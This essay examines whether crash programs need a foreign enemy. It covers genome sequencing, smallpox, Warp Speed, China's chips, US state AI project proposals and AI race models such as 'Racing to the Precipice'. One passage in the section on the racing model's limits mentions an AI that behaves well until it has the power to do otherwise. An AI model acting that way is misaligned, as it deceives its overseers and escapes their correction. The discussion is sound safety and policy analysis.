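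The funders of the Human Genome Project responded to Celera, a private competitor, much as a government might respond to a foreign rival. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, sharply increased its funding within days. The American agencies concentrated their money on the largest laboratories and decided to produce a rough draft first. In June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the project's draft and Celera's together. The public project finished in April 2003, more than two years early, and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

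Celera shows that a competitor can speed up a project without threatening anyone's security. It cannot explain why the Human Genome Project began, because governments had already been funding the project for eight years when Celera entered in 1998. The example is weaker evidence against the claim that *crash programs* need an enemy, because the project was unhurried until 1998 and cost roughly $200 million a year on average, a small fraction of Apollo's annual cost.

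Smallpox eradication had even less of a rival. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that WHO eradicate the disease worldwide, and its members agreed the next year. The campaign made slow progress until 1967, when WHO began an intensified program under Donald Henderson, an American. That year smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed about two million.

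The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, which stayed usable in hot countries, while the United States supplied money and many of the experts. Field workers found that they could stop the virus from spreading without vaccinating everyone, as long as they found each outbreak quickly and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the world free of smallpox in 1980.

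The intensified smallpox eradication program cost about $300 million, roughly $2 billion in today's money, and the affected countries paid around two-thirds of it. It was small for a megaproject and was spread over dozens of national campaigns. The Cold War still had some influence, since both superpowers wanted credit in newly independent countries. Both could also gain directly. The United States, for example, was spending well over $100 million a year on vaccination and quarantine against a disease it no longer had, and could stop once the virus was gone.

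Neither case fully tests whether crash programs need an enemy, because government sponsors and WHO did not spend almost whatever it took to move fast. Operation Warp Speed, which the United States started in May 2020 to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is a better test. The government backed several vaccines based on different technologies. It paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, knowing some doses might have to be thrown away. It committed more than $10 billion in 2020, and regulators authorized the first two vaccines that December.

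Operation Warp Speed, the American crash program for COVID-19 vaccines, shows that an urgent danger can take the place of a foreign enemy. Some officials did want to beat China and Russia to a vaccine, but more than 80,000 Americans had already died when the program began, which was reason enough to hurry. The program's success also owed much to earlier research, and one of the first two vaccines, Pfizer's, received a large advance order but no federal money for its development.

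### China's chip program

China's attempt to make its own advanced computer chips is a crash program whose outcome is still uncertain. The foreign threat is economic and technological. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it has tightened the rules several times since.

The effort began before those restrictions. The Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and gave it a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) traced how official attitudes changed, using about half a million science and technology articles published in Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. For years, China had tried to build up its own technology while staying connected to foreign suppliers. Edward Snowden's revelations about American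 surveillance in 2013, and American restrictions on Chinese technology companies from 2018, moved officials toward self-reliance for the sake of security.

Tan and colleagues think these shocks mattered because they gave agencies with different priorities something to agree on. Gagarin's flight had a similar effect in Washington. A 2022 order known as Document 79 set a 2027 deadline for ending dependence on Western information and communications technology, according to ITIF's *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025).

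The hardest part is a machine that prints the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it sell them to China. Chinese manufacturers can still make some advanced chips on older equipment by printing some layers several times, as SMIC did for a phone Huawei released in 2023, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

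In December 2025 Reuters reported that scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Former ASML engineers had helped reverse-engineer the company's technology, and some worked at the laboratory under false names. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but it had not produced working chips. The government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and sources compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

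The report relied largely on anonymous sources. Producing the light is also only one step, since the machine needs extremely precise mirrors, which China has struggled to make. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made this way until 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know that the method works and have taken apart older machines.

Later that month, Reuters reported that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. The government has also continued the program when the United States relaxed its controls. In December 2025, President Donald Trump agreed to let the American company Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had told customs agents to block the chip, although officials soon approved some purchases.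 China seems to want its own industry even when it can buy from abroad, which fits Aum and Wang's idea that ambition drives such programs as well as insecurity.

So far, American restrictions have given China's program higher priority and a clearer goal, but they have not guaranteed good projects. In 2017, a company in Wuhan announced an advanced chip factory worth nearly $20 billion. The plan had collapsed by early 2021, leaving unfinished buildings. In 2022, investigators began corruption cases against managers of the national chip fund. A working commercial machine would be strong evidence that outside pressure can speed up a technology, but it would be difficult to tell how much of the progress came from American pressure and how much from a program China had already begun.

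### Whether threats unite Americans

To fund a crash program for ten years, a democracy needs support that lasts through several elections. Many writers expect a frightening rival to create that support in the United States by leading Americans to put aside their differences. The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested this idea in three ways in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021).

She first collected speeches in Congress about 30 countries that caused 71 security crises for the United States between 1873 and 2015. A computer program then predicted from the words alone whether each speaker was a Republican or a Democrat. If it was right only half the time, the parties were talking about a country in the same way. In the past, speeches tended to be less partisan during crises, but the effect was small, depended heavily on a few crises before 1940, and has since disappeared.

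Myrick then used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to compare how Republicans and Democrats rated the president. The gap between them narrowed a little during crises. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, half the effect had gone and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect may have lasted longer in violent crises. Election years widened the gap by two to four times as much as crises narrowed it.

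In June 2019 Myrick gave most of 2,500 American adults a short report about threats from China. Some were told that nonpartisan experts had written it, and others that it came from the Trump administration. Republicans and Democrats differed less over how threatening China was when the report was attributed to experts. When it was attributed to the administration, Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not, which made the gap between the parties twice as large as among people who read no report. No version made people in either party like the other party noticeably more.

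The messenger may matter less when both parties already agree. By 2023 Republican and Democratic leaders were both describing China as a threat. In a new version of the experiment that September, the warning made people in both parties more willing to support measures such as higher military spending, whether it came from President Joe Biden, Trump or experts. It still did not reduce their dislike of each other. Schwartz and Tierney (2025), in *Us And Them*, found that a vivid threat did reduce polarization, but only when policymakers agreed about it. The vivid threat also made people more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China.

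None of these experiments tested whether people would pay for a large project year after year, and Congress can fund one without its members liking each other. In 2022 it passed the CHIPS and Science Act with votes from both parties. The act provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, partly because of fears that China would attack Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced chips. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to get rid of the act. Congress kept it and that July increased a tax credit for chip factories. Fear of China had helped the act win a majority, and the factories had given many legislators a reason to keep funding it, but neither stopped a new president from attacking his predecessor's program.

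Myrick also argues that polarization makes foreign policy swing further when one administration replaces another, according to Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026). A ten-year program will usually have to survive at least one change of administration. If voters associate the threat with one party, a warning that helps start the program may also make the program easier for the other party to cut later.

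### Which claims survive

Crash programs do not always need a foreign enemy, since Operation Warp Speed had none. But governments rarely spend heavily to save time unless they expect serious harm from waiting, and in the cases here they most often feared harm from a hostile state. No peacetime program without a foreign rival has taken as large a share of the American economy as Apollo did.

A threat is not enough to start a program, as Germany's decision in 1942 showed, or to make one succeed. The N1 and the nuclear-powered aircraft both had money and a powerful rival, and both failed. The cross-national studies make it plausible that threatened countries innovate more over decades, which is a different claim from saying that foreign threats give crash programs their political priority.

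A foreign threat can help sustain support for a program, but usually not by itself. The Soviet threat helped keep the nuclear aircraft program going for fifteen years, while the American chip subsidies survived a hostile president with help from the regions that received them. Myrick's evidence suggests that a new foreign danger would unite Americans briefly at most, so a program that needs ten years of funding would have to find other supporters before that unity ended.

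## The race with China as an argument for a state AI project

Since 2024, American officials and writers have often compared AI with the Manhattan Project, with China in Germany's place. Some of them want a state AI project, a program that a government funds and directs to build the most advanced AI. By late November 2026, the United States had not publicly started one, though officials had used the Manhattan Project's name to promote other things.

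| Date | Proposal or action | What it is | Money | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | One writer's case for a state project | None | None |
| November 2024 | Congressional commission's call for an AGI program | Advice to Congress | None yet, and no sum named | None |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Policy plan with race rhetoric | Agencies' existing budgets | Instructions to federal agencies |
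| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | A project to use AI in science | Energy Department's budget | Executive order |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary pledge by companies | None | None |
| 4 October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating body | No separate budget announced | Advice, and powers agencies already have |

### From an essay to a task force

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027 and might then improve itself within about a year into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He expected the government to take charge in 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies combining their work more or less voluntarily and their researchers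 moving to a secure site.

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a similar idea first in its annual report. Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* quotes the commission's request for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and calls the evidence for a Chinese race "threadbare". SpaceNews counts 32 recommendations in the report, which also asked Congress to treat space as an arena of competition with China.

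The commission wanted some of the powers General Groves had used to build the atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, it asked the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating, the modern counterpart of the wartime AAA rating. It also wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies.

President Trump's administration adopted the Manhattan Project comparison more readily than the proposal for a state AI project. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" (Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*). The July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, directed agencies to speed up permits for data centers and remove rules that slowed AI companies, but it did not propose that the government build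 AGI.

The Genesis Mission is the only real project in the table. The executive order that created it compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research in areas such as fusion energy and new materials. It provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million in related awards. The project has a government customer and specific technical goals, which helped the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but it aims to use AI, not to build a superintelligence.

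On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force is therefore a task force on AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

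The task force has 120 days to write a report for Trump, which would be due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers risks to banks, power plants, farms and water supplies, as well as whether AI companies should have to tell the government when someone breaches their systems. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Neither this task force nor the one the Justice Department announced in November has scientists building an AI system. The Justice Department's group was set up to coordinate prosecutions and protect American technology, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

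### The new Congress

A state AI project would need support from Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027 after winning both houses in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) predicts a sharp change from the Republican Congress, which mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it.

The leading Democratic proposals would regulate private companies. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists independent audits before a model's release, mandatory reports of safety incidents and liability for developers. Trump can veto such bills, and most would need 60 votes in the Senate, so the author expects hearings and investigations to come sooner than laws.

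Some Democrats want to stop the race. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt the training of any system that uses more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. The leading models passed that threshold years ago. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both bills are still in committee. Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

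Kennedy and Eisenhower both saw the Soviet Union as the rival, though they disagreed about how much a race with it was worth. American politicians now disagree about whether the main danger is China or AI itself, which makes it harder to build a long-term coalition for a state AI project.

### The case for getting there first

Supporters of a state project start from the claim that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". Aschenbrenner compared the likely result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with better technology destroyed Iraq's army and lost very few soldiers.

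A lead of a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and each side's research output doubles every d months. The leader's output is then 2^(L/d) times the follower's. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as productive if output doubles every year, and 64 times as productive if it doubles every month. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on growth becoming closer to the monthly rate.

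That kind of growth would have to last long enough, and the follower would have to be unable to copy the results. Experiments also need chips, and new weapons need factories. The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and using the small stockpile of those years would have meant starting another war. Supporters can reply that superintelligence would be a far greater advantage, which may be true, but there is no earlier case to check this against.

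The security argument is easier to evaluate. An AI model's weights are the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner thought AI companies were poorly prepared for a state intelligence service, so American investment might give China the same system. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo and colleagues, concluded that no company could yet reliably protect its weights from the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take government help.

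A state project would not solve this completely, since even Los Alamos had a spy, Klaus Fuchs. Thieves can also copy much of what a model can do without its weights, by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, blames distillation for much of China's apparent progress. Moving the weights to a guarded building would not stop it as long as the public could use the model.

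Supporters also argue that stopping would be pointless because China would continue. Clayton made a version of this argument when he took over the task force, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with AI's other dangers (quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a two-year lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, while a two-month lead would not.

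If all of these claims are true, a state project is hard to argue against. Even someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous might prefer that a democracy build it first. But the argument that a rival will not stop assumes that the rival is trying to build the same thing.

### What China is trying to build

Jacob Helberg, another member of the commission, told Reuters in November 2024 that "China is racing towards AGI". According to ThePrint's report of his remarks, he also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the American military. That role gave him an interest in making the claim, though it does not show that the claim is wrong.

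Chinese policy documents mostly describe a goal other than building AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could meet all of these targets without building AGI.

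Kyle I. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He described a Chinese effort that covers every layer of the AI industry, from chips to applications. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors similarly hold that American companies are the ones racing to AGI.

The commission's own research supports them to some extent. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) says China has gone "all in" on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Factories that use these models produce data that developers can use to improve the next ones. *Two Loops* warns that export controls on chips may not prevent this, because running an existing model takes much less computing power than training a leading one. A Manhattan Project for AGI would be an odd response to this serious economic challenge.

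The commission's priorities have also broadened. In 2025 it asked for a national effort to stay ahead of China in quantum technology, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then its vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Reuters report. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on Chinese data and on China's attempt to control the whole AI technology chain, "from wafer to weights".

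Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, went further and described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. A government can benefit from companies' ambitions without having ordered them, as the American government does.

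Spending is harder to interpret. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China would invest as much as 700 billion yuan (about $98 billion) in AI that year, with up to 400 billion yuan coming from the government. That total was about a quarter of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested in 2025. But 400 billion yuan is nearly 0.3 percent of China's GDP, not far below the share that Apollo took at its peak. By that measure China may already have something close to a crash program, except that the money is spread over chips, data centers and thousands of applications, while Apollo had one goal.

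China's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence of how urgently it is pursuing AI. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its future within two or three years would presumably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing has limited purchases of Nvidia's H200, and seems to have accepted slower AI progress to protect its own chip industry. However, UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports the commission's findings that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced products and that Chinese companies have used them remotely through data centers in Malaysia.

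On this evidence, China probably wants to lead in AI but is not running a state sprint to superintelligence. I am much less confident about the next few years. Stalin changed his priorities within two weeks of Hiroshima, and a secret program might leave few traces. American officials misjudged the missile gap even though they had much more intelligence about Soviet missiles than the public has about Chinese AI. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) considers how either country might gain or lose power as AGI develops. It notes that prospects for talks have improved since Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

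### A narrow lead

China can be close behind the United States without aiming at superintelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

The figures, from Stanford's AI Index, compare scores on a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Leading models had scores somewhat above 1,200, so nine percent was a bit over 100 points and two percent about 25. The standard rating formula turns a difference of D points into a probability of winning:

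P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

People prefer the American answer about 65 percent of the time when the lead is 105 points, and about 54 percent when it is 25 points. The gap did shrink a lot, but it measured which answers people liked in short conversations, so it is weak evidence of which model could do better research. The data also end in early 2025.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The House committee's joint report of November 2026 describes Chinese open models as close to the frontier, but the commission finds that China still lags significantly in computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions.

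People use the narrow gap to argue for opposite policies. Supporters of a state project see a rival seven months behind as a reason to hurry, while Abiri takes the gap as evidence that no lead lasts, so the country gives up safety for very little. Either could be right, depending on how much AI speeds up research. A seven-month lead matters enormously if research output doubles every month, but not very much if it doubles every year. The Manhattan Project's leaders had to guess about Germany's progress, but American AI companies know roughly how far ahead they are because Chinese developers publish many of their best models.

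### What people use the race for

Race framing describes the development of a technology as a contest between nations that one of them must win. Americans mostly used it during the Second World War and the Cold War to argue for a larger role for the state, but with AI they have often used it to argue that the state should do less.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, collects examples of the race with China being used to argue for looser rules on AI. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and in the same submission asked for relief from US states' AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by the states. The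 ban's supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if the time gained becomes a lasting lead, if rules slow developers down, and if arriving sooner makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. His evidence on the lasting lead is good but limited. His claim that good rules often speed up innovation is weaker, since much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and findings about cleaner car engines may not apply to AI. But he does not need that claim, because a rule that delays development by two months and prevents a serious accident can still be worth having.

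Business leaders also invoke the rivalry with China to answer criticism of their industry. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a nine-gigawatt data center in Utah, told critics on CNN that halting data center construction would let China take over. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, answered worries about surveillance by saying that people would have far fewer rights if America were not in the lead. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article, quotes both and treats the Chinese threat as a performance to sell an unpopular industry. That goes too far, because companies can profit from invoking a threat that is real, such as Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

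Some writers cite China to argue for ordinary public spending that doesn't require a race to superintelligence. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned the value of talent and steady research funding from the Manhattan Project, a lesson the United States may forget. The House committee wants an American alternative to cheap Chinese open models, which it compares to the Huawei telephone equipment that the government later paid to remove.

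It is less clear whether race framing persuades the public. Myrick's 2023 experiment suggests that it might, since warnings about China raised support for military spending in both parties. But a proper test would present the Chinese threat to some people as a reason to fund AI or relax its rules, give others no reason, and compare their answers. Without such a test, general polls are only weak evidence. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible.

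By 2026, after several years of hearing about the race with China, 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers being built in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by Common Dreams. Landes reports that about 33 measures restricting data centers passed in local votes in November. Most of these voters were worried about electricity bills and noise, and fear of China evidently did not outweigh those concerns. They may still want the United States to win the race, but without data centers near their homes.

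### What a Manhattan Project would cost now

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peaks. With GDP at about $32 trillion in 2026, the same share would be $128 billion a year, or roughly five times NASA's budget. It would also exceed all the intelligence spending the government disclosed for fiscal 2024, about $106 billion, so hiding it as Congress hid the bomb's funding would be very difficult.

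For AI, however, $128 billion is not an extraordinary amount. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to 2026 | $128 billion a year | 0.4% |
| Planned investment by four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |
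| First Genesis Mission awards, December 2025 | $0.3 billion | 0.001% |

The companies' plans are nearly six times as large as the scaled-up peak of either program. Adjusted for inflation, they are about four times what the United States spent on both programs from start to finish. The comparison overstates AI spending somewhat, since the $725 billion also pays for ordinary cloud computing, Amazon's warehouses and buildings in other countries. But if only a third of it went to AI, the companies would still be investing almost twice the Manhattan Project's scaled-up peak.

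In 2024, Aschenbrenner found the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, surprisingly small beside the trillion dollars a year he expected companies to invest by 2027. A government that matched that share would add about 18 percent to the four companies' planned spending, which seems unlikely to be decisive on its own.

State priority could still provide things that companies have trouble buying. Helberg called energy and permits a bottleneck and suggested that the government could help by approving data centers faster. A DX rating could move an AI project ahead of other buyers of electrical equipment. It would help much less with advanced AI chips, because the project would largely be taking them from AI companies such as Google and OpenAI, whereas Groves took parts from ships and aircraft in 1943.

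The government could also make the companies combine their computers. Suppose three companies have equal computing power, and the amount used to train leading models grows fourfold a year, near the low end of Epoch AI's estimates. Combining their computers would then equal log 3 / log 4 = 0.79 years of growth, or about nine and a half months. That is slightly longer than the average American lead over China, so the merger might more than double that lead. But the gain would happen only once, and the merger would put everyone under one management. Three separate companies that disagree about how to build AGI are less likely to all make the same mistake, and the Manhattan Project deliberately kept several routes to the bomb open.

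A state project could also pay for work that earns no revenue, such as strong security, which slows researchers down, and long safety tests, which delay a product while competitors sell theirs. A government that cared about security and safety could accept these delays, but it could also require or pay private companies to do most of this work. Since money is also already abundant, the strongest reason for a full state project is control over what the companies build and when they release it.

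### Objections to the comparison

The historian Adam Tooze thinks this difference in who pays makes the Manhattan Project a misleading model. In a Financial Times column that also appeared in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project") (Tooze, 2026), he describes the bomb project as the model of state industrial policy run by technical experts. The project began an era of large government grants to universities, a system the Trump administration opposes. AI came instead from companies that made search engines and sold advertising. They first paid for it with their own cash and then turned to Wall Street.

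Tooze also thinks the comparison is too flattering. The people who made the bomb were scientists, soldiers and officials fighting fascism. The central figures in AI are businessmen with large conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about extinction and ask to slow down, people immediately suspect them of protecting their market position. He adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not humanity, a danger that came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

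The contrast between state and private work is less sharp than he makes it, since contractors did much of the work on the bomb and Apollo. But the government chose the goal and was the only customer. Private companies are building AI because they expect to sell it to everyone, and they would probably continue if China were not a rival. AI is therefore a poor example of a technology that needs an enemy to attract money. The rivalry affects what the government allows more than what the companies spend.

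In the security magazine War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons criticizes nuclear comparisons more generally but finds one useful similarity. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many people dislike both arrangements. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage when a leader uses it, a released model does most of its damage later, when some of its many users use it to cause harm. Nothing in the history of nuclear weapons resembles giving the public a powerful system and letting people adapt it.

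Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with these threats. A state project could help by taking decisions about release away from a few executives. If the president made those decisions alone, that would reproduce the arrangement that makes Americans uneasy about nuclear weapons. If officials justified the project as a race, they would find it hard to explain why they were moving slowly.

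## How race framing could make a state AI project dangerous

A government that builds AI to beat China has a reason to skip work that slows the project down, including safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, the danger depends heavily on how bad each side thinks losing would be and how close it thinks its rival is. Race framing tends to change both beliefs.

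### How the racing model works

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could finish if it took no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, the disaster harms every team equally.

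A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Some Americans took roughly that view of the Soviet Union when they said "better dead than Red".

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win with an AI that is safe with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins, and the follower's expected value is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

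s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, which is s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is at least e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula for the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability.

The table shows what happens when the leader's true lead is 0.2. In the last two rows, the leader believes its lead is only 0.1.

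| Believed lead | Enmity | Safety the leader chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

The leader's safety halves if enmity (e) doubles or if its believed lead (Δ) halves. A politician raises e by saying that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe, and lowers the believed Δ by saying that China is about to catch up. If the government believes both claims, safety can fall to a quarter of its earlier level without any change in China.

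The last two rows go beyond the original model, in which nobody is mistaken about the lead. With e at 0.4, a leader that underestimates its lead still wins but gives up safety unnecessarily, which reduces its expected value from 0.5 to 0.25.

Overestimating the lead also hurts the leader. If the leader thinks it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the follower can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.55. The leader then gets 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, which is still more than it got by underestimating. When e is 1, the leader does not value a rival's safe win at all, so overestimating leaves it with nothing because it loses, while underestimating leaves it with 0.1. Officials who hate the idea of losing therefore have a reason to believe the more alarming estimate of a rival's progress, even though acting on it makes a disaster more likely.

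### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.2 represents, or how much enmity there is between Washington and Beijing, so the percentages can show whether the danger rises or falls but not how large it is.

The model also assumes that any added safety slows development. In a LessWrong discussion titled *AI arms race*, readers objected that an AI may need some safety to work at all, and one suggested adding a government regulator. The objection is partly right, because a company can't easily sell an agent that wrecks its customers' servers, and an army would not want one either. But this only gives developers a reason to fix failures that show up in ordinary use. It gives them much less reason to guard against an AI that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise.

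Each team also chooses its safety level only once, whereas real developers can change speed as they learn more. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. When the danger of a catastrophe is low, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and jointly holding back are both stable, so firms facing the same risk could do either. Faster progress on safety favors holding back, but no rate of progress rules out a race.

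*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a simpler game, in which two players each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 points each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 points if there is no disaster and nothing if there is. If p is the chance of disaster, playing unsafe against a safe player has the higher expected payoff when (1 − p) × 121.6 is greater than 59, or when p is below about 51.5 percent.

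A safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4. Two unsafe players each earn (1 − p) × 68, so being unsafe remains the better response to an unsafe opponent until the risk p passes about 92 percent. Between 51.5 and 92 percent, each player does best by copying the other. At a risk of 80 percent, for example, a player who is sure that the opponent is racing will race too, but would hold back against a cautious opponent.

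### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider war between the racers, which these models leave out. They take two assumptions from people who want a race and ask what else follows from them. The first assumption is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states put survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.

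If China's leaders believe this too, they would see an American project as a threat to their survival and have a reason to stop it before it finished. They might attack data centers with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger and find problems with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that would be hard because it would need enormous data centers, a lot of electricity and many researchers. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

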